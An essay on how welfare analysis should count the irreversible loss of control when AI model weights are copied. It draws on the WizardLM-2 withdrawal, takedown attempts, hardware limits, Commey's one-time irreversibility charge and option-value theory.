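# Irreversible losses from copied AI model weights, and how welfare analysis should count them

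## What is lost when model weights are copied

The weights of an AI model are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. Once copies exist outside the owner's control, nobody can reliably recall them, so a policy that allows copying gives up the option to withhold the model later. The resulting losses are called nonrecallable losses, and they bear on any decision to publish a model's weights. Welfare analysis, the part of economics that adds up a policy's benefits and harms for everyone it affects, can count them in several ways. An analyst can subtract a separate one-time charge, estimate the value of the lost option, count only the continuing harm that the copies do, or set a limit that no benefit can outweigh. On another view, withholding a model also destroys options, and the analyst should count the losses on both sides.

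### The WizardLM-2 withdrawal

On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft research group posting as WizardLM announced three language models in *Introducing WizardLM-2!*. It put the weights of two of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to download. Both came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute them. The larger, WizardLM-2 8x22B, has 141 billion parameters, and the group ranked it close behind a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

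Microsoft deleted the weights within hours. The group apologised the next day for missing toxicity testing, a required step that checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar abuse. According to Wiggers (2025), in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*, the group promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

By then other people had the files. A copy was back on Hugging Face by 16 April, when the user xzuyn proposed a correction to its description in *Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine* (2024). The group's own chat server appears to have carried a link to several more copies, as Android Authority noted in *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024). 404 Media judged in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. That judgement has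 held up so far. The user alpindale still offers the weights under the original licence in *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, on a page that lists 9,808 downloads in a month.

The deletion mostly affected people who used the group's older models, which Microsoft took down along with the new ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the time that users had been downloading those models more than a hundred thousand times a month and that removing them broke a number of open-source projects. Software that fetched an older model from its usual address got an error, while people who wanted WizardLM-2 could still find a copy.

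The spread of WizardLM-2 probably did little harm. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had the testing firm Vijil put 9,900 provocative prompts to the model and published the outcome in *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b*. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100 (higher is better), against 89.46 for the public model on which Microsoft had built it, though it did slightly worse than that base model on a small set of 50 adversarial prompts. The test is weak evidence about other dangers because it covered only toxicity, and OctoAI was already hosting WizardLM-2 and had a commercial interest in a good result. The timing matters more here than the score, because the result arrived after the copies had spread, when Microsoft could have done nothing about a terrible one.

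### How weights and capabilities spread

Weights determine how a model responds to its input. They are the product of very expensive training, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts them at the centre of the debate on openness. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may not release the training data or full code, so outsiders usually cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose, and this can remove the refusals that the developer built in. Fine-tuning takes little money or effort compared with the original training.

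Under controlled access, the weights stay on machines the provider owns or rents, and users send requests and receive answers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider can check who its users are, limit how much they use and block them at any time. The provider can do none of this with a copy that runs on somebody else's hardware, and it usually cannot see what that copy does. Controlled access also has drawbacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which builds a welfare model of release decisions, notes that the provider may see users' confidential prompts and may exclude people through price or eligibility rules.

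Owners give weights away on purpose only by publishing them, but weights can also leak. Meta did not make the weights of its original LLaMA model openly available, yet a leaked version circulated widely, according to the OSAI Index, a catalogue of how open various models are. In 2023, the WizardLM group built a model on LLaMA and published only the difference between its weights and Meta's, so users had to add Meta's weights to get a working model. This formally respected Meta's restriction, but the leak had already made Meta's weights easy to get.

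Outsiders can also steal weights, or obtain similar capabilities without them. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one until the smaller one imitates much of its behaviour. The larger model's weights stay with its provider, but some of its capability spreads, and the developer of the smaller model may publish that model's weights. Commey adds two more routes to a comparable capability, access bought through intermediaries and releases by competitors, and uses the word "substitute" for whatever an actor ends up with. A lab that chooses controlled access therefore runs some risk of losing its weights, and even if it keeps them secure, it may lose exclusive control over what they can do.

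### Copies, harms and choices

People call a release irreversible for at least three reasons, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

People who call the copying of model weights irreversible may mean that the copies cannot be withdrawn. Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button" because anyone can download, copy and pass on the weights indefinitely. Others may mean that some harm to the people and things affected by a model's use cannot be undone, or that a decision-maker can no longer revise a choice, whatever the decision-maker has learned since.

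Copies of WizardLM-2 are permanent but have caused little known harm. Harm can also be permanent when no weights are copied. If an attacker uses a hosted model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the provider can close the attacker's account and withdraw the model the same day. The provider still has every choice about the model, but the death is as permanent as one caused with a downloaded model. An analysis that counted an extra loss for irreversibility whenever somebody might die would have to count it for controlled access too.

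When copies of a model cannot be recalled, the lost choice can also be worth a great deal or almost nothing. It is worth little if the lab would have published the model in every foreseeable circumstance, because the lab was never going to withhold it. The same is true if equally capable models are already available to everyone, because withdrawing this one would achieve little even if it were possible.

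A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot undo a release. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's bar for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI can change its mind as long as it keeps the weights secure. Developers do sometimes publish weights after a wait. OpenAI released those of the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing the model, by Commey's count. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it opened hosted access in July 2026. Microsoft tried to withdraw the weights of WizardLM-2 after publishing them and could not.

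A lab that withholds a model's weights now can still choose later whether to release them, but a lab that releases them now can no longer control who has access to them. This asymmetry does not by itself establish that waiting is better. Releasing the weights later does not make up for the months people went without them, and someone may steal the weights while the lab waits, so that it no longer has the choice. The asymmetry is also specific to weights. A provider can close a hosted service after opening it, although it cannot retrieve the answers the service has already given or undo a model that somebody has distilled from them.

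### What partial recall can still do

A developer still has some influence over a model after release. It cannot destroy every copy, but fewer people may use the model if it becomes harder to find, riskier to use or too expensive to run.

Hosting sites can remove files, but people who have already downloaded them can upload them again. Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a family of small image-generating models, on 22 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). M-vdBerg, a user who had downloaded one of the models on or around 30 July, put it back on Hugging Face after the original disappeared from the site. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg describes the upload as byte-identical to the download, relies on the permissive MIT licence for the right to share it, and gives no reason for the original's removal. M-vdBerg also offers to take the copy down if a rights holder asks. Microsoft could therefore probably get this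 mirror removed by sending a message, but it would be relying on one stranger's goodwill and hoping that nobody else had kept the file.

Removal works no better when the hosting site acts on its own initiative. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that a user had stripped of its safeguards and advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found another stripped GLM-5.3 by the same user still on the site. In July, the site had held more than 6,500 models with tags for missing safeguards. Stokel-Walker also makes the best case for removal, which is that determined criminals can strip a model themselves, but hosting a stripped model makes it available to everyone at the press of a button. A takedown may deter idle or unskilled people, but it does little about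 an actor with a copy on a private disk.

Licence terms are weaker still. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models served Chinese military purposes. National rules also stop at borders. Commey observes that China regulates the companies that offer AI services to its public, but its rules give nobody the power to recall copies held abroad. Where a developer has chosen a permissive licence, as Microsoft did for WizardLM-2 and Mage-Flow, people who share the files can point to the developer's own permission.

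Hardware requirements are the most effective limit on who can use copied weights, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips used for such models. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises takes at least eight high-end chips, even at reduced numerical precision, and costs about $200,000 before servers. Many people who could download these weights could not use them. Renting computing power costs less up front, but it means a company can once again turn a customer away.

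Hardware requirements exclude users by wealth rather than intent, so a hostile state can afford 64 accelerators when a small hospital cannot. The barrier also falls over time as engineers compress models and distil them into smaller ones that run on a single chip. Some models need little hardware from the start. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, while M-vdBerg puts the needs of Mage-Flow at 18 to 20 gigabytes. Once such models are copied, hardware does little to limit their use. For a model of Kimi K3's size, there may be a period of uncertain length when many of the copies can be neither recalled nor used.

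### Sunstein's two meanings of irreversible

Environmental lawyers and economists faced the same ambiguity long before anyone worried about model weights. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) begins by observing that every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. A person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people can never recover the use they would have had of that oil during those years. Objecting to a policy merely because it does something irreversible therefore means objecting to every policy, including doing nothing.

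Being unable to restore the old state of affairs is also not enough to make a loss serious. Sunstein treats restoration as a matter of degree, since people can often restore things at some cost, and he sees permanence in this sense as one aspect of how serious a harm is. Permanence makes a grave harm worse, but a trivial harm, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, remains trivial even when it is permanent.

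Two meanings of irreversibility remain. The first, from environmental economics, is the loss of flexibility. When a decision-maker does not know how large a loss will be but expects to learn more, it is worth paying something now to remain able to act on that knowledge later. Sunstein's main example is climate change. The second, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something distinctive, such as a species. People who mourn an extinct species are saying that it was valuable in its own way and that money cannot replace it, not that its value was infinite. Sunstein applies both ideas to public health in the later *Irreversibility* (2010), using the overuse of antibiotics as one example.

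The two meanings apply to copied weights at different points. Flexibility is lost as soon as the weights are copied, even if nobody ever misuses the copies. Unlike extinction, copying destroys nothing distinctive, because the original file remains intact. Distinctive losses occur only if people later use the copies to do something like kill a person or destroy an institution that nobody can rebuild. These are the losses that might call for limits instead of prices. An analyst who counts irreversibility against a release should specify which kind of loss they mean.

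### How a welfare sum works

A welfare analysis ranks policies by a single number, their total welfare. To calculate it, the analyst lists a policy's good and bad effects on everyone concerned, expresses them in a common unit, which may be money or an abstract measure of wellbeing, and adds them up. The goal is to maximise this total rather than the developer's profit, so a policy can be good for the developer but bad overall.

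Most effects of a model's release continue for years. Such an effect is called a flow and is measured as an amount per year. For example, a release might bring benefits of 20 units a year and harms of 11 units a year. When an effect is uncertain, the analyst usually enters its expected value, which is its size multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance each year of a harm of 500 units counts as 5 units a year. A one-time loss is a single amount, not an amount per year, so it cannot be added directly to a flow.

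To combine these flows, the analyst converts each one into its present value, the single amount today that is worth as much as the whole flow. This requires a discount rate, ρ (rho), which is the yearly rate at which later benefits and harms lose weight. With continuous discounting, an effect t years away has the weight e^(−ρt), where e is about 2.718. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, 100 units count as 95.1 if they arrive in one year, 60.7 in ten years, and 8.2 in fifty.

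It may seem that a flow which never ends must have an infinite value. It does not, because the weights shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. Take a constant flow of x units a year for ever and call its present value V. Let a very short time pass, a fraction dt of a year. In that time the flow delivers x·dt units. What remains is again a flow of x a year for ever, worth V at that later moment, and seen from today it has lost the fraction ρ·dt of its weight. So

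V = x·dt + (1 − ρ·dt)·V.

Subtracting V from both sides leaves ρ·V = x, so V = x/ρ. The integral of x·e^(−ρt) from zero to infinity is also x/ρ. For example, a bank account holding 200 units at 5 per cent interest pays out 10 units every year without the balance falling, so 10 units a year for ever are worth 10/0.05 = 200 units today.

This figure depends heavily on the discount rate. Commey's illustrative calculations use a rate of 35 per cent, at which the same 10 units a year are worth only 28.6, and 97 per cent of that value falls within the first ten years. At 5 per cent, a harm of 10 units a year has a present value of 78.7 if it stops after ten years and 200 if it never stops. The difference, 121.3, is what a guaranteed ability to end the harm in year ten would be worth today. Nobody has that ability with copied weights, though the harm may fade for other reasons.

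Commey puts these pieces together in a formula for the welfare W of a release policy:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the flow of benefits at time t and H(t) is the expected flow of harm. The integral sums benefits minus harms over all future times, with each time weighted by its discount factor. The last term, I, is a one-time deduction for irreversibility. If benefits and harms are constant, the formula reduces to W = (b − H)/ρ − I.

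A hypothetical example shows how the one-time charge can change which option is better. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, controlled access with annual benefits of 8 units, annual harm of 2 and no one-time charge has a welfare of 6/0.05 = 120. Open-weight release with annual benefits of 20 and annual harm of 11 has a welfare of 9/0.05 = 180 before any charge. Because release starts 60 units ahead, it is still better after a charge of 40 but worse after a charge of 80, even though the estimates of the model's annual benefits and harm are the same in both cases.

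The charge therefore needs its own justification. Commey reserves I for expected losses that come from the persistence of the copies and are not represented in the flows, and leaves ordinary misuse in H. In the example, the 11 units of harm a year already continue forever, so they include the misuse of unrecalled copies in year five and year fifty. A charge that covered the same misuse would count it twice.

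## The case for a separate one-time charge

Most writers on open weights treat irreversibility as a reason for caution but do not quantify it. Commey assigns it a number, which the analyst subtracts once from the welfare of any policy that makes the weights public. This charge is only one input to Commey's model, which mainly works out which users are delayed when a lab withholds an AI model. At the baseline values, however, the charge determines whether the lab should wait before publishing.

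### Four policies and three groups of users

In the model, a lab has already trained a dual-use AI model, one that can help both attackers and defenders, and must choose among four policies. Under controlled access, the lab hosts the model and keeps the weights. Under a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights up to two years later. Under safeguarded release, it publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove. Under minimally restricted release, it also publishes them immediately, but with fewer obstacles to both legitimate and malicious use.

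The lab's choice to release or withhold the model affects three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can strip out the safeguards if the lab releases the model, or look for a substitute if it withholds it. Opportunistic adversaries have fewer resources, and their number grows as access gets easier. Defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that use the model to protect systems.

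Withholding the model delays these groups by different amounts. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. In the baseline, adversaries need 1.05 years on average and defenders need 1.43, so controlled access delays defenders longer than the most dangerous attackers. Opportunistic adversaries rarely find substitutes, so withholding stops them most effectively.

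### What the yearly flows contain

The welfare formula is the one given earlier, except that each policy r has its own benefit flow b_r, harm flow H_r and charge I_r. The benefit flow includes privacy, competition, local control and the ability of outsiders to audit the model. It can turn negative if a policy brings surveillance or shuts people out. The harm flow has two parts:

H_r(t) = E[h(Δ_r(t))] + m_r

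The term m_r is the yearly misuse by opportunistic adversaries. The other part depends on Δ_r, the gap in capability between sophisticated adversaries and defenders:

Δ_r(t) = Δ₀ + q_S·X_S(t) − (q_D + η·n_r)·X_D(t)

Here Δ₀ is the gap before anyone has the model. X_S switches from 0 to 1 when the adversaries get the model or a substitute, and X_D does the same for the defenders. The numbers q_S and q_D measure how much capability each side gains. Defenders gain an extra η·n_r, where n_r is the breadth of the defending population and η is the protection that breadth adds. The function h converts the gap into yearly harm and is convex, so each further unit of gap adds more harm than the last.

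At the baseline values, the gap is 0.05 and harm is 0.459 units a year when neither side has the model. If only the adversaries have it, the gap is 1.15 and harm rises to 1.242. After a safeguarded release both sides have it, but the safeguards block 13 per cent of the defenders' gain of 1.50. The gap is then 0.05 + 1.10 − 0.87 × 1.50 = −0.155, and harm falls to 0.361 a year. A minimally restricted release gives defenders the full gain and lowers this part of the harm to 0.282, but it allows much more opportunistic misuse.

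These flows are all measured per year and continue indefinitely. Under Commey's rule, the charge I_r covers only the losses from persistence that the flows leave out. A fraud committed with a downloaded model therefore belongs in m_r, even if it happens ten years after the release. A rare catastrophe made possible by copies remaining in circulation could belong in I_r, if the analyst has not already included it in the harm flow.

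The rule defines the charge by subtraction, so its correct size depends on what the rest of the model contains. Two analysts who agree about every fact could use different charges if one models the harm flow in more detail.

### The argument from fixed policies

The strongest reason for a separate charge is that the lab in this analysis makes all its decisions at the start, when it commits to a policy and a timetable. Nothing that happens afterwards can lead it to withdraw the AI model.

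Suppose a lab could make two versions of a safeguarded release, identical except that one comes with a switch that lets the lab disable every copy. As long as nobody uses the switch, both versions bring benefits of 0.34 a year, harm of 0.361 from the capability gap and harm of 0.236 from opportunistic misuse. Under a fixed policy nobody ever uses it, so counting only the flows gives both versions a welfare of −0.732. But a lab that could have the switch at no cost should want it, because it could disable the copies if the release went badly. Subtracting a one-time charge from the welfare of the version without the switch correctly ranks that version lower.

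No such switch exists for copied weights, but the provider of a hosted model has something close to one, because it can withdraw the model. Leaving out the charge would give controlled access no credit for this power and so bias the comparison in favour of release. The analyst could instead add that credit to controlled access. This would rank controlled access and immediate release the same way, since only the difference between two policies affects their ranking.

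A fair criticism of the charge is that it stands in for the value of a lost option, and that the analyst should instead model the later decision about withdrawing the model directly. To do that, the analyst has to specify what the lab might learn, when it might learn it, and what it would then do. An analyst who cannot defend those details may do better with a single visible number that readers can change. A crude charge is also less misleading than none if the analyst has good reason to think that the power to withdraw a model is worth something.

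### Caution without a number

Many writers on open weights accept the premise behind the charge. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, an early and influential paper, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warned that a developer has no "undo" function if serious harm follows a release. They concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially", but might become safe to release once society was better prepared. They recommended staged release, special access for researchers, and risk assessments that consider how people might alter a model. They did not try to calculate the loss from irreversibility.

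Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) agree in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can roll back every copy, but they count removal by hosting sites as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. A charge for being unable to recall the weights should therefore be smaller than one that assumes takedowns achieve nothing. The report makes no policy recommendations and gives no figure.

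Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in tiers, with more openness for models that have proved safer. They do not take the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety, because people may discover a model's dangers only after its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

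Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model GLM-5.3, makes the same point in risk guidelines it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), call open-weight release "one-directional" and therefore set stricter capability thresholds for open models, which is a limit rather than a price. Z.AI also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while selected security partners tested the model, much as in Commey's defender-first window.

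Another argument for a charge is that a fixed set of weights may become more dangerous as people get better at altering it, whereas Commey holds opportunistic misuse constant after a release. Tse and colleagues note that safety training is the only protection that still applies once the weights are public, and that attackers can undo it with a small number of harmful examples. Training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has also defeated leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. The provider of a hosted model can fix a weakness for all its users at once. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version, but Seger and colleagues observe that malicious users have every incentive to keep the old one. Until somebody estimates how misuse changes over time, a charge can cover the harm that a constant rate misses.

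None of this determines the size of the charge. Someone could agree with all of these authors and still think that the loss from irreversibility is close to zero for most models, or that it exceeds all the benefits of release combined. But a welfare analysis that omits the charge sets it to zero, which is hard to reconcile with what these authors say if the flows don't account for recall either.

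### The baseline ranking

Commey's baseline charge is 0.38 for safeguarded weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted weights and zero for controlled access. The units are normalised, so they do not correspond to any amount of money or number of lives. The last column of the table shows what the other baseline values imply if every charge is zero.

| Policy | Benefits per year | Opportunistic misuse per year | One-time charge | Welfare | Welfare without charges |
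|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.025, then 0.236 | 0.38, on publication | −1.067 | −0.732 |
| Safeguarded release | 0.34 | 0.236 | 0.38 | −1.112 | −0.732 |
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0 | −1.459 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted release | 0.40 | 0.620 | 0.52 | −1.955 | −1.435 |

All the totals are negative because the model includes some harm from adversaries even if nobody ever obtains the AI model, so only the differences between policies are informative. Controlled access does poorly despite little opportunistic misuse and no one-time charge. For part of the time under that policy, adversaries have a substitute and defenders do not, and this period accounts for about a third of the harm from the capability gap. Minimally restricted release comes last mainly because it has more than two and a half times as much opportunistic misuse as safeguarded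 release.

The defender-first window ranks first at a length of 1.72 years, but it leads immediate safeguarded release by only 0.045. That lead depends entirely on the charge, which applies when the lab publishes the weights. At the baseline discount rate of 35 per cent, a charge of 0.38 applied after 1.72 years counts as only 0.21 today, so waiting reduces it by 0.17. The window's other effects, including the benefits that people miss while they wait, reduce the lead by about 0.13 on balance.

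Without the charge, the best window length is zero, which is the same as immediate safeguarded release. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best length stays at zero until the charge on safeguarded weights reaches about 0.27, then jumps to about 1.3 years. Reducing the baseline charge by less than a third would therefore be enough to change the advice to wait.

The charge has less effect on whether the lab should ever publish. Controlled access would overtake immediate safeguarded release at a charge of about 0.73, but the defender-first window would still rank above both. With windows capped at two years, controlled access ranks first only if the charge exceeds about 1.17, roughly three times the baseline value. Almost any charge would drop minimally restricted weights below controlled access, because they start only 0.024 ahead.

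At a discount rate of 35 per cent, the one-time charge of 0.38 is equivalent to a loss of 0.133 every year for ever. Commey is in effect assuming that irreversibility does a little more than half as much harm as all the opportunistic misuse expected from a safeguarded release. Readers can use this more familiar harm to judge whether the charge is too high or too low, although the yearly amount changes with the discount rate.

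The gap between the two charges on open weights is harder to justify than the charges themselves. Commey gives release a positive charge because nobody can recall copied parameters, but that is equally true of safeguarded and minimally restricted weights, so the additional 0.14 needs another explanation. Default safeguards may discourage unskilled people from causing rare, lasting harm as well as ordinary misuse. If so, the extra charge reflects who is likely to use the copies, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the loss of the ability to recall them.

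### What happens when the assumptions vary

Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, spread systematically over their ranges. The charge on safeguarded weights varied from 0.15 to 0.65, and the extra charge on minimally restricted weights from 0 to 0.30. Safeguarded release was the best policy in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 per cent.

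Raising the extra charge makes minimally restricted release win less often and has little other effect. That policy wins at 11.4 per cent of the points in the lowest quarter of the charge's range and at 2.2 per cent in the highest quarter. The share for controlled access falls only slightly, from 19.1 to 17.7 per cent. A higher charge on a competing policy cannot make controlled access worse, so this decline must come from the other twelve inputs, which also differ between the two groups of points.

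This is a weaker test of the one-time charge than it may seem, because it varies the surcharge for having fewer safeguards. The basic charge for nonrecallability applies to both kinds of open release. Most of the points that minimally restricted release loses probably go to safeguarded release, its closest alternative, which cannot be recalled either. The result suggests that a surcharge can steer a lab towards keeping the safeguards, but not that charging for irreversibility favours keeping the weights private.

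The winning shares also depend on the ranges the analyst picks. When Commey narrowed all thirteen ranges, controlled access won at 7.7 per cent of the points. With ranges wider than in the main scan, it won at 32.3 per cent. The shares count points in a design, so a policy that wins at 43.6 per cent of them does not have a 43.6 per cent chance of being right. Even the widest ranges keep the charge on safeguarded weights at 0.05 or more, so the scans do not cover the view that open weights should carry no separate charge.

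The typical margins suggest that the charge is large enough to matter. Half of the winning policies beat the runner-up by less than 0.227, well below the baseline charge of 0.38. Adding or removing a charge of that size could change many of the closer results, though it would not affect the comparison between two policies that both incur the full charge.

### What evidence could fix the charge

Commey describes all the baseline values as illustrative assumptions and did not estimate any of them from data. The paper lists six quantities the model needs that nobody has measured, such as the time adversaries take to find a substitute and the harm done by people whom only a public release would enable. The list does not include the one-time charge, which may be harder to measure than any of the six.

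Delay is easier to quantify, at least in principle, because researchers could study what users lose in a month without a model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another model of release timing, includes a penalty for every round in which the lab withholds the model from adversaries, and Commey deducts 0.10 for each year of a defender-first window. The charge for irreversibility has no such unit, because it compares a release with an otherwise identical release that somebody could recall, and nobody has ever observed a release that could be recalled.

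Rare disasters make the problem worse. A charge of 0.38 might represent a 1 per cent chance of a lasting loss of 38 units. Suppose that developers had published 100 comparable models and no such loss had followed. If the risk were 3 per cent per release, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no losses, so the record could not confidently rule out a risk just below 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, the charge would be 1.14, close to the level at which controlled access becomes the best policy. If the true risk were zero, this part of the charge would disappear and the lab should publish at once. A hundred harmless releases are compatible with both conclusions, and newer models are more capable than those already released.

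Attempted withdrawals would be more informative than the total number of releases. For each one, researchers could record why the developer wanted the model back, how many people kept using it, and what harm they did that a successful recall would have prevented. WizardLM-2 would count as a very small loss, since the toxicity results gave Microsoft little reason to regret the copies. These records would still miss developers who regretted a release but didn't try to withdraw it because they knew it would be futile. Researchers would also need to know what people do with private copies, and Tse and colleagues stress how little of this can be observed. They suggest monitoring abuse of similar hosted models, which helps estimate ordinary misuse but is less useful for estimating losses from persistence.

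Tests before release can narrow the range. OpenAI deliberately trained its gpt-oss models to perform malicious tasks and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. A result like that supports a low charge, since a recall would achieve little. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI used its own internal standard, without outside oversight, and compared its models with a baseline that keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable. If every developer assigns itself a charge of nearly zero because the previous model is already public, no analysis includes the accumulated loss.

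Evidence may be more useful for ranking charges than for setting their size. A model that never learned dangerous material should carry a lower charge than one that merely refuses to discuss it, because refusals are easier to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful examples out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. The charge should also rise with capability. Commey interprets Anthropic's policy in this way, since it requires stronger safeguards and security once a model crosses a capability threshold. Estimates for open weights are more uncertain than those for hosted models, according to Tse and colleagues, so an analyst should use a range of charges, not a single value.

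An analyst who cannot estimate the charge can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. In the baseline, the decision changes to waiting before publication at a charge of about 0.27, and to never publishing at about 1.17. Experts who could not put a figure on the loss from irreversibility might still be able to judge whether it is more than twice the first-year harm from opportunistic misuse of a safeguarded release, or only a small fraction of that harm. Both levels depend on assumed benefits, harms and substitution times, so a lab would have to recalculate them for its own model before relying on them.

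## The case for pricing the lost chance to decide later

Commey assumes the size of the one-time charge, but in the 1970s economists studying land and wildlife found a way to derive such a charge. They argued that the charge for an irreversible act should equal what the decision-maker could have gained by choosing later with better information. An analyst can calculate it after specifying what the decision-maker might learn and what each choice would then be worth.

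The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) later analysed its properties. In the standard version, a planner must decide whether to develop a tract of wild land, and development is permanent. The planner doesn't know what the land would be worth if it stayed wild, perhaps because nobody has studied its plants, but later research will answer that question.

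The usual way to handle such uncertainty is to replace each unknown benefit with its expected value and choose the option with the larger total. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method is biased towards development. Land developed now stays developed whatever the research finds, but a planner who waits can preserve the land if the plants turn out to be valuable and develop it otherwise. The usual method leaves out this advantage because it values the wild land as if the planner had to make the same choice in both cases.

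The chance to decide later has value even to a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about expected values and so is indifferent between a certain 10 units and an even chance of 20 or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, place extra value on first steps that preserve flexibility, whether or not the planner dislikes risk. Flexibility has this value because choosing the best action separately for each outcome gives an average result at least as good as choosing one action for all outcomes.

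### Traeger's two periods

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives the clearest account of the idea. It deals with ecosystems and investments but applies equally well to model weights. In period one, a lab either releases a model's weights (x₁ = 1) or withholds them (x₁ = 0). Because nobody can undo a release, x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1 in period two, while x₁ = 0 leaves both choices open. Between the periods, the lab learns θ, which stands for everything it did not know at the start. Total welfare is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ).

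In a hypothetical example, releasing the weights now gains 10 in period one. In period two, a released model yields a further 20 with probability 0.8 or a loss of 60 with probability 0.2. A withheld model yields 0. All amounts are present values, and the lab knows by the start of period two whether release would bring the gain or the loss.

The value of releasing now is V(1) = 10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 14. The value of withholding depends on what the lab can do next, and Traeger distinguishes three cases:

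- **Now or never.** The lab will never release the weights if it doesn't release them today. Withholding is then worth V_N(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] = 0.
- **Postponement without learning.** The lab can release the weights in period two but learns nothing first. It picks the action with the better expected value, so V_P(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. Release in period two has an expected value of 16 − 12 = 4, which is better than 0, so V_P(0) = 4.
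- **Postponement with learning.** The lab finds out θ and then chooses, so V_L(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. It releases the weights if the outcome is good and withholds them if it is bad, which gives V_L(0) = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16.

The formulas for the two kinds of postponement differ only in the order of the maximum and the expectation. Without learning, the lab chooses the option with the highest average value across outcomes, whereas with learning it chooses the best option for each outcome and the analyst then averages the resulting values.

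Three differences between these values matter for the decision:

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | V(1) − V_N(0) | 14 − 0 = 14 |
| Simple option value (SOV) | V_P(0) − V_N(0) | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Quasi-option value (QOV) | V_L(0) − V_P(0) | 16 − 4 = 12 |

A conventional analysis reports net present value, the advantage of releasing now over never releasing. Simple option value is the value of being able to release later even if the lab learns nothing. Quasi-option value is the value of learning before that later decision, given that the lab has withheld the weights so far. Neither option value can be negative, because a lab can always ignore an opportunity or a piece of information.

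Traeger's rule is to act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV. The two option values add up to V_L(0) − V_N(0), because V_P(0) cancels. NPV is V(1) − V_N(0), so the rule is equivalent to V(1) > V_L(0). In the example, NPV is 14 and the option values add up to 12 + 4 = 16, so the lab should wait, even though releasing now is much better than never releasing.

Comparing what the lab gives up by waiting with what it avoids gives the same answer. The lab gives up the 10 units it would have gained in period one, but avoids a 20 per cent chance of losing 60, an expected loss of 12. It still gets the later gain of 20 if the outcome is good, so waiting is better by 2.

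Counting the option to wait considerably lowers the risk a lab should accept when it releases a model. If the other numbers stay the same, a lab that compares only "release now" with "never release" should release whenever the probability of the bad outcome is below 37.5 per cent. A lab that can wait and learn should release now only if that probability is below about 16.7 per cent. Between these two levels, releasing now passes the conventional test but is worse than waiting.

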